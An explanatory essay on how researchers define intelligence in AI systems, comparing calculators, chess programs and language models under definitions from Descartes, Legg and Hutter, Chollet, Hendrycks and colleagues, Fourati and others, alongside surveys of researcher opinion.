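# What counts as intelligence in an AI system: breadth of tasks, the calculator objection and the question of understanding

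## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence in a machine. Much of their disagreement is about breadth, which is the number and variety of tasks a system performs acceptably, regardless of how it does them. A pocket calculator has almost no breadth, because it does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any person but does nothing else. A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. The same model can translate a letter, write a computer program and answer a question about a medicine, though it does few of these things as dependably as the calculator adds. Even so, some researchers call the model intelligent, while hardly anyone says that of the calculator.

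The calculator is a narrow system, one that performs a single function or a small fixed set of functions. A narrow system can still do its work well. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil described narrow AI in 2005 as performing its particular function at human level or better. People still rank such systems below themselves because a person can do so many other things.

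From there it is a short way to a claim about minds:

1. One language model performs many different tasks acceptably.
2. A narrow device performs one task, or a few, however well.
3. Performing many different tasks takes intelligence (or understanding), and performing one does not.
4. So the model is intelligent (or understands).

People who find this argument natural tend to leave step 3 unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Step 3 can be read in two ways. It may define "intelligence" as breadth, which makes the conclusion true by definition and of little interest to anyone who uses the word differently. Or it may treat breadth as evidence of intelligence, because intelligence is the most likely cause of breadth. The argument is then only as strong as the case against other causes, such as a vast store of memorised answers.

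In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus attack the reasoning behind recent claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the all-round competence of a person) already exists. They say general intelligence has always meant flexible competence over a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and they argue that strong results on individual, often well-known tasks are not sufficient evidence of it.

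### How one model does many tasks

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains simply how these models work. Text enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every token that might come next.

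In the main phase of training, pretraining, engineers run the network over an enormous body of text and compare its probabilities, at each position, with the token that really came next. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy. For a text of T tokens x₁ … x_T it is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. If the network gave that token a probability of one half, the position adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms); if it gave one in a hundred, 4.6. An automatic procedure then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle starts again with more text.

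A network can learn to translate without anyone writing a translation routine. Its training text includes bilingual pages, programs with comments that explain them, and medical textbooks. The network will predict the French half of a bilingual page better if its weights somehow encode which French phrases go with which English ones, so training pushes the weights that way. Training also adjusts the same weights to predict the programs and textbooks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, credit a network design, the Transformer, and in particular its attention mechanism, with making this practical. At each position in the text, attention computes how relevant every earlier position is and blends in information from each in proportion to its relevance. During training the hardware can do this for all positions of a passage at once, which lets developers use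 huge datasets and produce one generalist model instead of many specialised ones.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then on human preferences. In the second step, people judge which answers are better, and training makes similar answers more likely. Lin stresses that both steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top.

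After that the weights stay as they are. A user's request goes into the context, the stretch of text that the model currently has as input, and in the simplest case the context is all that differs between a translation job and a programming job. The words "translate into French" make French tokens probable; a request for a sorting function makes code probable. Software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, over and over, until the answer is complete. With a calculator the user picks a function by pressing the key for it, and an engineer had to provide the key. With a language model the user describes the job, which may be one that no engineer had in mind. (Many products also wrap the model in a harness, software that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts, so the breadth of a product need not be the breadth of the model inside it.)

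Critics often conclude from this description that a system that only predicts the next token cannot understand anything. Keller and Eisenmann reply that the critics misjudge optimization, and that a simple training objective does not rule out cognition in the resulting system. Lin likewise denies that the trained model is a table of ready-made completions. The reply seems right, but it only removes an argument against understanding. A network could lower its loss by encoding how the things described in the text relate to each other, or by storing an immense number of shallow regularities, and an engineer could not tell which had happened from the loss alone.

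### Performance, intelligence, understanding, consciousness

Debates about language models often treat four separate questions as one: whether the system performs well, whether it is intelligent, whether it understands what it is dealing with, and whether it is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that system.

Performance is easy to measure, since a tester can set problems and count the right answers. That count can't establish intelligence until someone defines the word, because a calculator gets full marks in arithmetic and few people would call it intelligent. Whether a system understands is a separate question. A child who has memorised the multiplication table up to twelve scores perfectly on any test within the table but cannot work out 13 × 14. A calculator can, but given a story about thirteen crates of fourteen bottles, it cannot tell that it should multiply.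 Both can perform well while lacking part of what people ordinarily mean by understanding multiplication.

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues draw on philosophy and cognitive science to make questions about what a machine understands more precise. One useful term is functional understanding, which means using a concept reliably across its cases, including new ones, and implies nothing about conscious experience. The child and the calculator each have some of it. Lin uses the term in much the same way and contrasts it with human-like understanding, which involves a body and lived experience. On Lin's reading of the evidence, current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains and no human-like understanding. Two people may therefore agree about every observable fact even though one says that models "obviously" understand and the other says that they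 "obviously" do not.

Consciousness matters, but it can be set aside here because the evidence for breadth is evidence about behaviour, and inferring experience from behaviour is a separate and much harder step, even for animals. Edward Wasserman of the University of Iowa has spent more than forty years teaching pigeons conceptual tasks, some of which he thinks would thwart most people. He considers the birds quite intelligent, but in an interview for Nautilus' *The Evolutionary Arc From Pigeon Brains to Machine Consciousness* he is highly sceptical that anyone can equate intelligent behaviour with inner experience. Since decades of such experiments have not settled whether pigeons have inner experience, a language model's scores are unlikely to settle the question for language models.

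### Descartes and the universal instrument

The idea that breadth separates a reasoning being from a mechanism is much older than computers. René Descartes put it forward in part five of the *Discourse on Method* (1637; English text in the IntraText library). He imagined machines that look like human bodies and imitate human actions, and thought there were two sure ways to tell that they were not really people.

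One test was conversation. Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, and even fitting ones, such as crying out that it was hurt when somebody touched it in the right place. But he thought it could never arrange words in enough different ways to reply to the meaning of whatever people said in front of it, as even the dullest human being can.

The other was range. Machines might do many things as well as people or better, but they would fail at others, and those failures would show that they acted from the arrangement of their parts and not from knowledge. He wrote that reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. He called it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough arrangements for every kind of occasion in life. In the idiom of the time, the phrase meant too unlikely to take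 seriously, though not contradictory.

He also saw that superb narrow performance posed a difficulty for his view, and he used it to support that view. Some animals do certain things better than people do. He argued that if this proved they had minds, they would have more reason than any human being and would surpass us in everything, yet the same animals show no skill at all in many other things. A clock made of wheels and weights keeps time more exactly than a person can, but nobody thinks the clock has reason. This is an early form of the calculator objection, the argument that a calculator performs superbly without being intelligent, so good performance alone does not show intelligence.

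Descartes argued that a machine without reason would fail at some task. Step 3 of the modern inference reverses this and holds that a machine that copes with every task must have reason. The reversal depends on his premise that a mechanism can gain breadth only by adding a special part for each action. The calculator fits this premise, but a language model does not appear to, since no engineer installed one part for French and another for programming. An admirer of Descartes must therefore accept either that the model has some share of reason, which he called a universal instrument, or that he was wrong about what mechanisms can do, in which case breadth is not a mark of reason.

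There are ways to avoid choosing. His standard was all the occurrences of life, and a system that deals in text falls well short of that. It is also possible that training has produced a great many special arrangements inside the network, which would rescue his premise; only a look at the internals could tell. And he would surely have made much of the uneven record of current models, brilliant at one thing and foolish at its neighbour, because for him patchiness was the giveaway. (People are patchy too, though perhaps less strangely.)

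### A live disagreement

Writing for the magazine Undark in September 2026, the journalist Sara Talpos asked five experts whether AI can ever match human intelligence. They were the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Anima Anandkumar, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, reports that the panel mostly held that machine and human intelligence are fundamentally different. Bender placed the difference in the way people attach meaning to words. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) also denies that "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies. If she is right, the question of whether AI is intelligent isn't about any particular thing. Mitchell makes a more limited claim in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. She grants that language models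 appear to understand language but denies that this shows they understand it as humans do.

Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, disagrees with the majority. He thinks human and machine intelligence are fundamentally the same, with limited differences due to what each is made of, and he complains that the experts assert a difference without saying what produces it. He suspects they do not know, since nobody can say how humans attach meaning to words either. The complaint has some force because it is awkward to say that a machine lacks something nobody has identified, though one can know that two things differ before knowing why.

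*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger but older survey of language-technology researchers, conducted in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. Its 327 respondents had each published at least twice in the field's main venues in the preceding three years, and they made up about 5% of all who qualified. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand natural language in a non-trivial sense. The figure rose to 67% for a model that also had access to images or other data. Only 36% thought that text-based tests could measure understanding even in principle, so some respondents must believe that a machine could learn to understand from text but that no text-based test could establish that it had.

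The even split deserves some caution. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should use. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the membership of the field's professional association. Agreement in a more representative sample might well have been below half. The item also concerned what some possible model *could* do, not what any model of 2022 did.

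For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues collected 303 complete survey responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in language technology, machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields. Only 29% agreed that current systems built on language models are intelligent, and 40% thought that future systems of a similar kind would be. When respondents marked which items on a list of living and artificial things were intelligent, the models ranked between ants and amoebas. About 56% of students called current systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers did not.

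The respondents agreed much more on what the word should mean. More than 80% chose generalization (handling new types of data and situations), adaptability and reasoning as criteria, and over half judged current systems lacking in each. Another 86 people started the questionnaire but did not finish it, and many of them stopped when the questions about intelligence began.

A related survey, described in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, found that more than three-quarters of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods alone would produce AGI. They were forecasting where current methods will lead, so a person could share their doubt and still think that today's models understand a good deal.

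Only about a third of the respondents to Højer and colleagues listed understanding as something current systems lack. Højer and colleagues take this as a change since 2022, when opinion was evenly split on whether a possible model could understand. The comparison is shaky because the newer question was about the shortcomings of current systems, and respondents may have left understanding unticked because they were unsure. The figures do bear on whether researchers treat intelligence and understanding as one question. If 71% deny that the systems are intelligent and at most 36% list understanding as missing, then at least a third of the sample denied intelligence without listing understanding as missing.

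## Definitions of machine intelligence and where each puts a calculator

Criteria such as generalization, adaptability and reasoning can separate intelligent machines from unintelligent ones only if someone states how to measure each criterion and how much of it is enough. Several researchers have tried to do this. Applying their definitions to a calculator is a useful check, because it shows whether each definition matches the common view that a calculator isn't intelligent, and for what reason.

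### Tasks that would take intelligence in a person

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined the field in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quotes this definition to illustrate an old view that intelligence is a collection of skills at particular tasks.

By Minsky's definition, the calculator is a great success for AI. Multiplying 4,817 by 392 in one's head takes concentration, a good memory and some schooling. Psychologists have long counted such skill towards intelligence, and the standard Wechsler test for adults includes arithmetic. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) notes that people once regarded memory and calculation as hallmarks of human intelligence, and that both are now trivial for a machine.

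Minsky's defenders could say that he was describing a field of research, not claiming that each of its products is intelligent. They could also deny that long multiplication takes intelligence even in a person, because anyone who follows the method taught in school gets the right answer. But they would then need a separate account of which tasks do take intelligence, and Minsky's definition doesn't contain one.

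Chollet cites the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo's observation that, paradoxically, the field has been very good at building systems that perform such tasks without having intelligence. Chollet contrasts Minsky's definition with one that Hernández-Orallo paraphrased from John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who wanted machines to do tasks they had never seen and nobody had prepared them for. A calculator clearly fails this definition, and so does an ordinary chess program.

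### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter condensed a large stock of existing definitions (Chollet counts 70) into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far (observations, rewards and the agent's own actions) and gives a probability for each possible next action. How the agent works inside doesn't matter.
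- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward. Chess with a reward for winning is one environment, and a quiz that displays sums and pays for right answers is another.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
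- E is the set of all such environments that a computer program can describe.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many, so they give simpler ones more weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts, which they consider part of intelligence. When an IQ test shows 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but an examiner would mark that wrong.

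Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its V in the chess environment is very high, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so that environment has a small weight. Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else because it only plays chess, so its total is very low. They rank it below an extremely simple learner, a program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did next and what reward followed. This program takes the action with the best record nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it can learn simple regularities in very many environments where Deep Blue learns nothing. Legg and Hutter think this is the right order for a measure of *general* intelligence. They remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player,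 while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had worked on it.

The formula also separates better learners from worse ones. Suppose an environment rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The simple learner can't exploit this, because its table doesn't record its previous action. A program with a longer table can, so it scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It always picks the action with the greatest expected reward across all environments consistent with its experience. Legg and Hutter admit they don't know where a human would rank. Much of the brain handles the human senses, so a person might score no better than some learning algorithms.

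No program can compute K in general, so nobody can compute Υ exactly for any real system. Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition and leave a practical test for later, which might sample random programs as environments.

#### A world of three environments

A toy case is easy to compute. Take a world with only three environments, whose shortest programs are 3, 5 and 10 bits long. The weights are 2⁻³ = 0.125, 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031 and 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001. Let arithmetic be the 10-bit environment. A calculator scores 1 there and 0 in the others:

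Υ(calculator) ≈ 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

A weak learner that collects half the available reward in every environment gets:

Υ(learner) ≈ 0.5 × (0.125 + 0.031 + 0.001) ≈ 0.079

The learner comes out about 80 times as intelligent, although it earns only half marks in arithmetic.

On a different reference machine, arithmetic could have the 3-bit program, and the environment that previously had it could need 10 bits. The same learner would still score 0.079, but the same calculator would score higher, at 0.125.

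Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine and that nobody has found an elegant solution. Changing the machine alters K by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two machines. A small constant hardly matters to a complexity of thousands of bits, but the weight falls exponentially with K, so the seven bits in the toy case multiply the weight of arithmetic by 128. Legg and Hutter expect the effect on rankings to be minor for highly capable agents, provided the reference machine is simple, and they say the order of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

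The toy case exaggerates the danger, since a real calculator would also score nothing in many other simple environments. But someone could still rig the measure through the choice of reference machine. On the kind Legg and Hutter use, the weights add up to at most 1. A machine that reserved a one-bit program for arithmetic would give arithmetic a weight of ½, leaving at most ½ for everything else, so no agent that failed at arithmetic could beat the calculator. Requiring the machine to be "natural" doesn't help much, because ordinary computer chips have addition built in. The calculator's near-zero score therefore depends on a prior judgement that arithmetic is not among the very simplest things. That judgement seems reasonable, but it comes from outside the formula.

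### Profiles modelled on people

A measure over all computable environments gives no extra weight to anything people care about. Other researchers start from human abilities and ask how much of that range a machine covers.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade systems by both performance and generality. Performance runs from level 0, "No AI", through "emerging", "competent" (as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" and "virtuoso" to level 5, "superhuman", and each level has a narrow and a general category. They class calculator software and compilers as narrow systems at level 0, Deep Blue as a virtuoso narrow system, and the chess program Stockfish as a superhuman narrow system.

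The calculator's placement is odd, because it beats every human at arithmetic and so, on performance alone, belongs at level 5 with Stockfish. It sits at level 0 because Morris and colleagues had already decided that it isn't AI. The table records that common intuition without explaining it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that the framework places the leading language models at "Emerging AGI", the first general level, and that it treated "Competent AGI" as a stage no public system had reached.

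*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on test scores. Ten broad abilities count for 10 points each, and a score of 100 means AGI.

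| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory storage reflect failures at tasks like recalling a shopping list days after a user mentioned it once. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this gap by giving models very long contexts, and hide unreliable recall by letting models search for facts. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for real breadth. Both scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

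A calculator could score at most 3 out of 100, because arithmetic is worth 2 of the 10 points for mathematics and quick basic sums are worth 1 of the 10 for speed. Its score would probably be closer to 1, since the arithmetic item includes word problems, which a calculator can't read. The test stops at the level of an educated adult, so multiplying twelve-digit numbers perfectly adds no points. GPT-4 and GPT-5 have full marks on both items, so no change in the weights of the test items could put a calculator ahead of either. This result is therefore more robust than the one from the toy case, although it depends largely on the adult ceiling.

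#### Averages and weak spots

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead. A system with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would, they say, suffer from a form of amnesia that severely limited it, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the single number but replaces the arithmetic mean, in which a strength makes up for a weakness of the same size. The replacement uses the generalized mean of n scores s₁ … sₙ:

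Mₚ = ((1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1, Mₚ is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the scores. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati's final score is the average of Mₚ over p from −1 to 1.

A system that scores 50 on all ten abilities and one that scores 100 on five and 0 on the other five both have an arithmetic mean of 50. The first system's geometric mean is also 50, but the second's is 0, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Fourati's final score is 50 for the first system and about 12 for the second. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small changes near zero. If the second system's five zeros rose to 1, its arithmetic mean would go from 50 to 50.5 and its geometric mean from 0 to 10.

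Applied to the profiles above, the method gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58 (Fourati uses a slightly different tally from the current one), a geometric mean of 16 and a final score of 24. The corresponding figures for GPT-4 are 27, 0 and 7. The 16 is questionable because GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean 0 if Fourati didn't replace zeros with one millionth. With ten abilities, a replacement value a thousand times smaller would halve the 16 to 8, and neither value fits GPT-5 better. Fourati also observes that 24 is close to GPT-5's results on a hard puzzle benchmark, but percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

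Whether one weakness should sharply lower the total score depends on the weakness. A person who cannot form new memories is badly disabled in almost everything. But a person who is both deaf and blind would score nothing, or close to it, on two of the ten abilities, and a strict geometric mean would then give that person no general intelligence. That is plainly wrong, so the ten abilities cannot all be essential in the way the geometric mean requires. The choice of average hardly matters for the calculator, which has at most 3 points spread over two abilities. Its arithmetic mean is at most 3, its geometric mean is 0 and its final score is below 1.

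Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoid the choice by giving no overall score. Their framework, also from Google DeepMind, lists eight basic faculties (perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning) and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give an AI system a broad set of unpublished tasks, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then plot the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each.

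In this scheme, basic arithmetic is part of mathematical reasoning, one of five kinds of reasoning. A calculator would outperform nearly everyone at arithmetic, but that is a small part of one faculty, and it would do worse than nearly everyone at most of the rest. Burnell and colleagues allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, so the scheme doesn't exclude deaf and blind people. A drawback is that there may be no way to rank two systems with uneven profiles. The three profiles in their paper are hypothetical, and they haven't yet published one of a real system. They say that good tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce.

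They also want to test whole AI systems, including built-in tools, but they admit that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

### The ability to learn

All the human profiles measure mainly what a system can do at the time of the test. Chollet thinks this is the wrong thing to measure. He argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, so the skill is little evidence of the system's own ability to generalize. When a person plays chess well, we may infer general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player had to use general ability to learn it. This inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in another way.

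He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Of two systems that start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks unknown in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. His formula, slightly simplified in notation, is:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the evaluator puts on solving it. The sum runs over the possible courses of training that bring the system to that level, each with its probability p. P stands for priors, the share of the solution built into the system from the start, and E stands for experience, the relevant information it took in during training. GD is generalization difficulty, roughly the share of the solution that neither the training nor the built-in knowledge supplies. A system scores high if it reaches high skill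 on a difficult task with little built-in knowledge and little training.

For example, two systems might solve the same single task, with ω × θ = 1 and one course of training. For both, GD is 0.6 and P is 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2 and scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, while the second needs 0.5 and scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The first is twice as intelligent on this measure, although their skill is the same.

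A calculator's engineers built the whole solution to arithmetic into it, so P is 1, E is 0 and nothing remains to generalize. That makes GD 0 and the score 0 / 1 = 0. On every other task, the calculator never reaches the required level, however long anyone trains it, and again scores 0. Chollet distinguishes an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which has a fixed ability at one task. In these terms, the calculator scores 0 because it is a skill program, and its engineers are the intelligent systems that produced it.

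Chollet's definition classifies Deep Blue the same way as a calculator. With a chess program that learned by playing against itself, the learning procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. Language models are harder to classify. Their training procedure needs enormous amounts of text, so it looks inefficient on this measure. The trained model has fixed weights, like a skill program, yet it can pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, which looks like learning. Chollet allows a skill program some adaptation within its own task, but it is hard to apply that description to a model that does thousands of tasks. His practical test is ARC, a set of visual puzzles that assume only knowledge people probably have from birth, about objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry.

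Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, likes the informal definition but finds the mathematics unconvincing. Chollet measures the size of a solution by the length of the shortest program for it, as Legg and Hutter do for environments, so the choice of programming language matters here too. In its basic form, GD is one program length divided by another. Gurevich supposes that the lengths are 1 and 100, which makes GD 0.01, and then switches to a language in which every program is a million bits longer. GD becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost 1, so a task that was among the easiest now counts as one of the hardest. In the padded language, almost none of the calculator's solution would count as built in, P would shrink to about 0.0001, and the calculator's score on arithmetic would rise from zero to about 10,000.

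Nobody would choose such a language, and Gurevich grants that one could specify a sensible language with little information built in. He adds that no program can compute or even approximate these shortest lengths. In practice, the sentence about efficiency serves as the definition, and the formula compactly lists what ought to matter.

#### Adapting with too little

The computer scientist Pei Wang also ties intelligence to learning. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited processing power, must handle tasks that can arrive at any moment and have time limits, and may face tasks its designers didn't foresee.

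A calculator never meets these conditions. Its designers gave it all the knowledge its few functions require, it has enough time and memory for any sum it accepts, and it can't take on any other task. AIXI, the best possible agent by Legg and Hutter's formula, doesn't qualify either, because it needs unlimited computation. Legg and Hutter disagree with Wang about the concept itself. They consider only how much an agent achieves, while Wang thinks intelligence is precisely what a system needs when it can't compute the best answer. A language model meets part of his condition, since users bring it tasks that nobody planned for and it must answer within a limited context. But in the simplest case it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next.

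#### Does slow learning matter?

Language models need far more text than any child hears, so definitions of intelligence based on learning tend to count against them. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors claimed in *Nature* in 2026 that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. They reply that slow learning does not lower the ability a system ends up with. Two people may speak Mandarin equally well even if one took ten years longer to learn it.

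The employer might well prefer the faster learner if next year's work were in Korean. Past efficiency is evidence about future tasks, and a system that needed vast practice to reach its present skills may do badly where practice material is scarce. How much this matters depends on how often new tasks really differ from old ones. The reply is also incomplete as an account of intelligence. If only the ability reached counts, the calculator's perfect arithmetic counts in full, even though the calculator learned nothing. Chen and his co-authors therefore need breadth to exclude it, which Chollet does not.

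### No single scale

All these proposals assume that a machine could be more or less intelligent. The philosopher Tim Crane, of Central European University in Vienna, denies this in an interview for Arnold's *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026). He holds that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover, and that "intelligent" is an evaluative word like "moral" or "rational". People who think unintelligently are still thinking. We also call someone intelligent who is poor at logic but very good at dealing with other people. In Crane's view, those who reserve the word for performance on IQ tests are stipulating a narrow meaning and have discovered nothing about intelligence.

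Crane concludes that no single scale could rank people, machines and animals, with a famous philosopher at the top and a bacterium at the bottom. He also concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence, but he does not deny that people have cognitive capacities that science can study.

Calling intelligence evaluative doesn't by itself show that it can't be measured on a scale. Scoring gymnastics and grading a patient's recovery are both evaluations, and judges and doctors can do them because they have agreed on what to value. Crane's objection still applies to each of the formulas, because they are weakest in their choice of what to value. Chollet says that the ω in his formula expresses a subjective frame of reference and that he isn't offering the one true definition. Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability 10 points and describe these weights as one of many possible configurations.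 Legg and Hutter weight environments by their simplicity on a chosen reference machine. They claim that their measure depends on no subjective criteria, but the choice of machine makes that hard to accept.

Some systems can be ranked even without agreement on how much each task should count. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. This rule doesn't settle the comparison between a language model and a calculator if the tasks include long multiplication without mistakes, because the calculator is more reliable at that. But the calculator would rank higher only if arithmetic counted for more than nearly all the other tasks combined. The lack of agreed weights therefore makes close calls between a person and a language model doubtful, but it casts much less doubt on ranking a language model above a calculator.

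Aguilera Briones reaches a similar diagnosis from a policy perspective. He sorts definitions of AGI by what each counts as an achievement and tests them on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under the graded levels, the human test profiles or skill-acquisition efficiency. Under definitions based on economic value, it couldn't be settled without evidence that the systems replace labour. He did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement more than it measures it. But he argues persuasively that better data about the machines won't make the definitions converge, because they measure different quantities.

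In a reply about Chollet's definition that Gurevich quotes, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant wrote that anyone proposing a model of intelligence must identify the important phenomenon in the world that it captures. The definitions above capture different phenomena, including range of success, resemblance to an educated adult and speed of learning, and a reader can care about only one of them.

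### The verdicts side by side

In the table, "likely" marks an inference from the definition where nobody has published a result.

| Definition | Calculator | Chess program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky: tasks that would take intelligence in a person | Qualifies as AI | Qualifies as AI | Qualifies as AI |
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable environments | Likely near zero, unless the reference machine favours arithmetic | Very low for Deep Blue, below a simple learner | Likely well above the other two |
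| *Levels of AGI*: performance and generality | Level 0, "No AI" | Virtuoso (Deep Blue) or superhuman (Stockfish), but narrow | "Emerging AGI" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: match with an educated adult | At most 3 out of 100 | Likely about 0 | 57 for GPT-5 |
| Fourati: the same abilities, with a penalty for gaps | Below 1 | Likely about 0 | 24 for GPT-5 |
| Burnell and colleagues: profile against a human sample | Likely top at one small part of reasoning and bottom at most else | Likely top at one kind of problem and bottom at most else | Likely uneven |
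| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Zero | Zero for a finished program | Likely low for the training procedure; disputable for the trained model |
| Wang: adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Likely none | Likely none for a fixed program | Likely partial, within a conversation |
| Crane: an evaluative word with no single scale | No rank | No rank | No rank |

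## The calculator objection and the claim that a machine is only a tool

Formal definitions of intelligence mostly put a pocket calculator at or near zero, though not always for the same reason. People who dismiss a calculator, or a language model, as "only a tool" also have different reasons in mind. At least four arguments use the calculator as their example, and each has its own premises:

- Narrowness: An intelligent thing can do many kinds of task. A calculator does one kind. So it isn't intelligent.
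- Borrowed meaning: To understand a sum, a thing must handle symbols that mean something to it. A calculator's digits mean something only to the people who read them. So it understands nothing.
- Known mechanism: If simple physical steps fully explain what a device does, it is merely computing. Such steps fully explain a calculator. So it is merely computing.
- Lack of purposes: An intelligent thing acts for ends of its own. A calculator serves only the ends of its user. So it isn't intelligent.

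*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005) prints a debate between the philosopher Larry Hauser and the computer scientist William Rapaport, held at a philosophy conference in Chicago in 1991. Hauser argued that a calculator he called Cal thinks, because calculating is thinking and Cal calculates. Few readers will accept this conclusion, but his rule for testing objections to it is sensible. Any standard a critic uses to exclude Cal must apply to people too, and it fails if it implies that people don't think or that nobody could tell whether they do.

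### Narrowness

In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credits Descartes with first suggesting that a machine with a finite number of states is inadequate. This argument depends on how one counts tasks, even for a calculator, which seems an easy case. An eight-digit calculator accepts ten million billion pairs of whole numbers for addition. Most people would call that one task because one short procedure covers every pair. By the same reasoning, a language model does one task, since it only ever computes probabilities for the next token. The model is broader than the calculator only if we count the jobs people want done, as nearly everyone does in practice.

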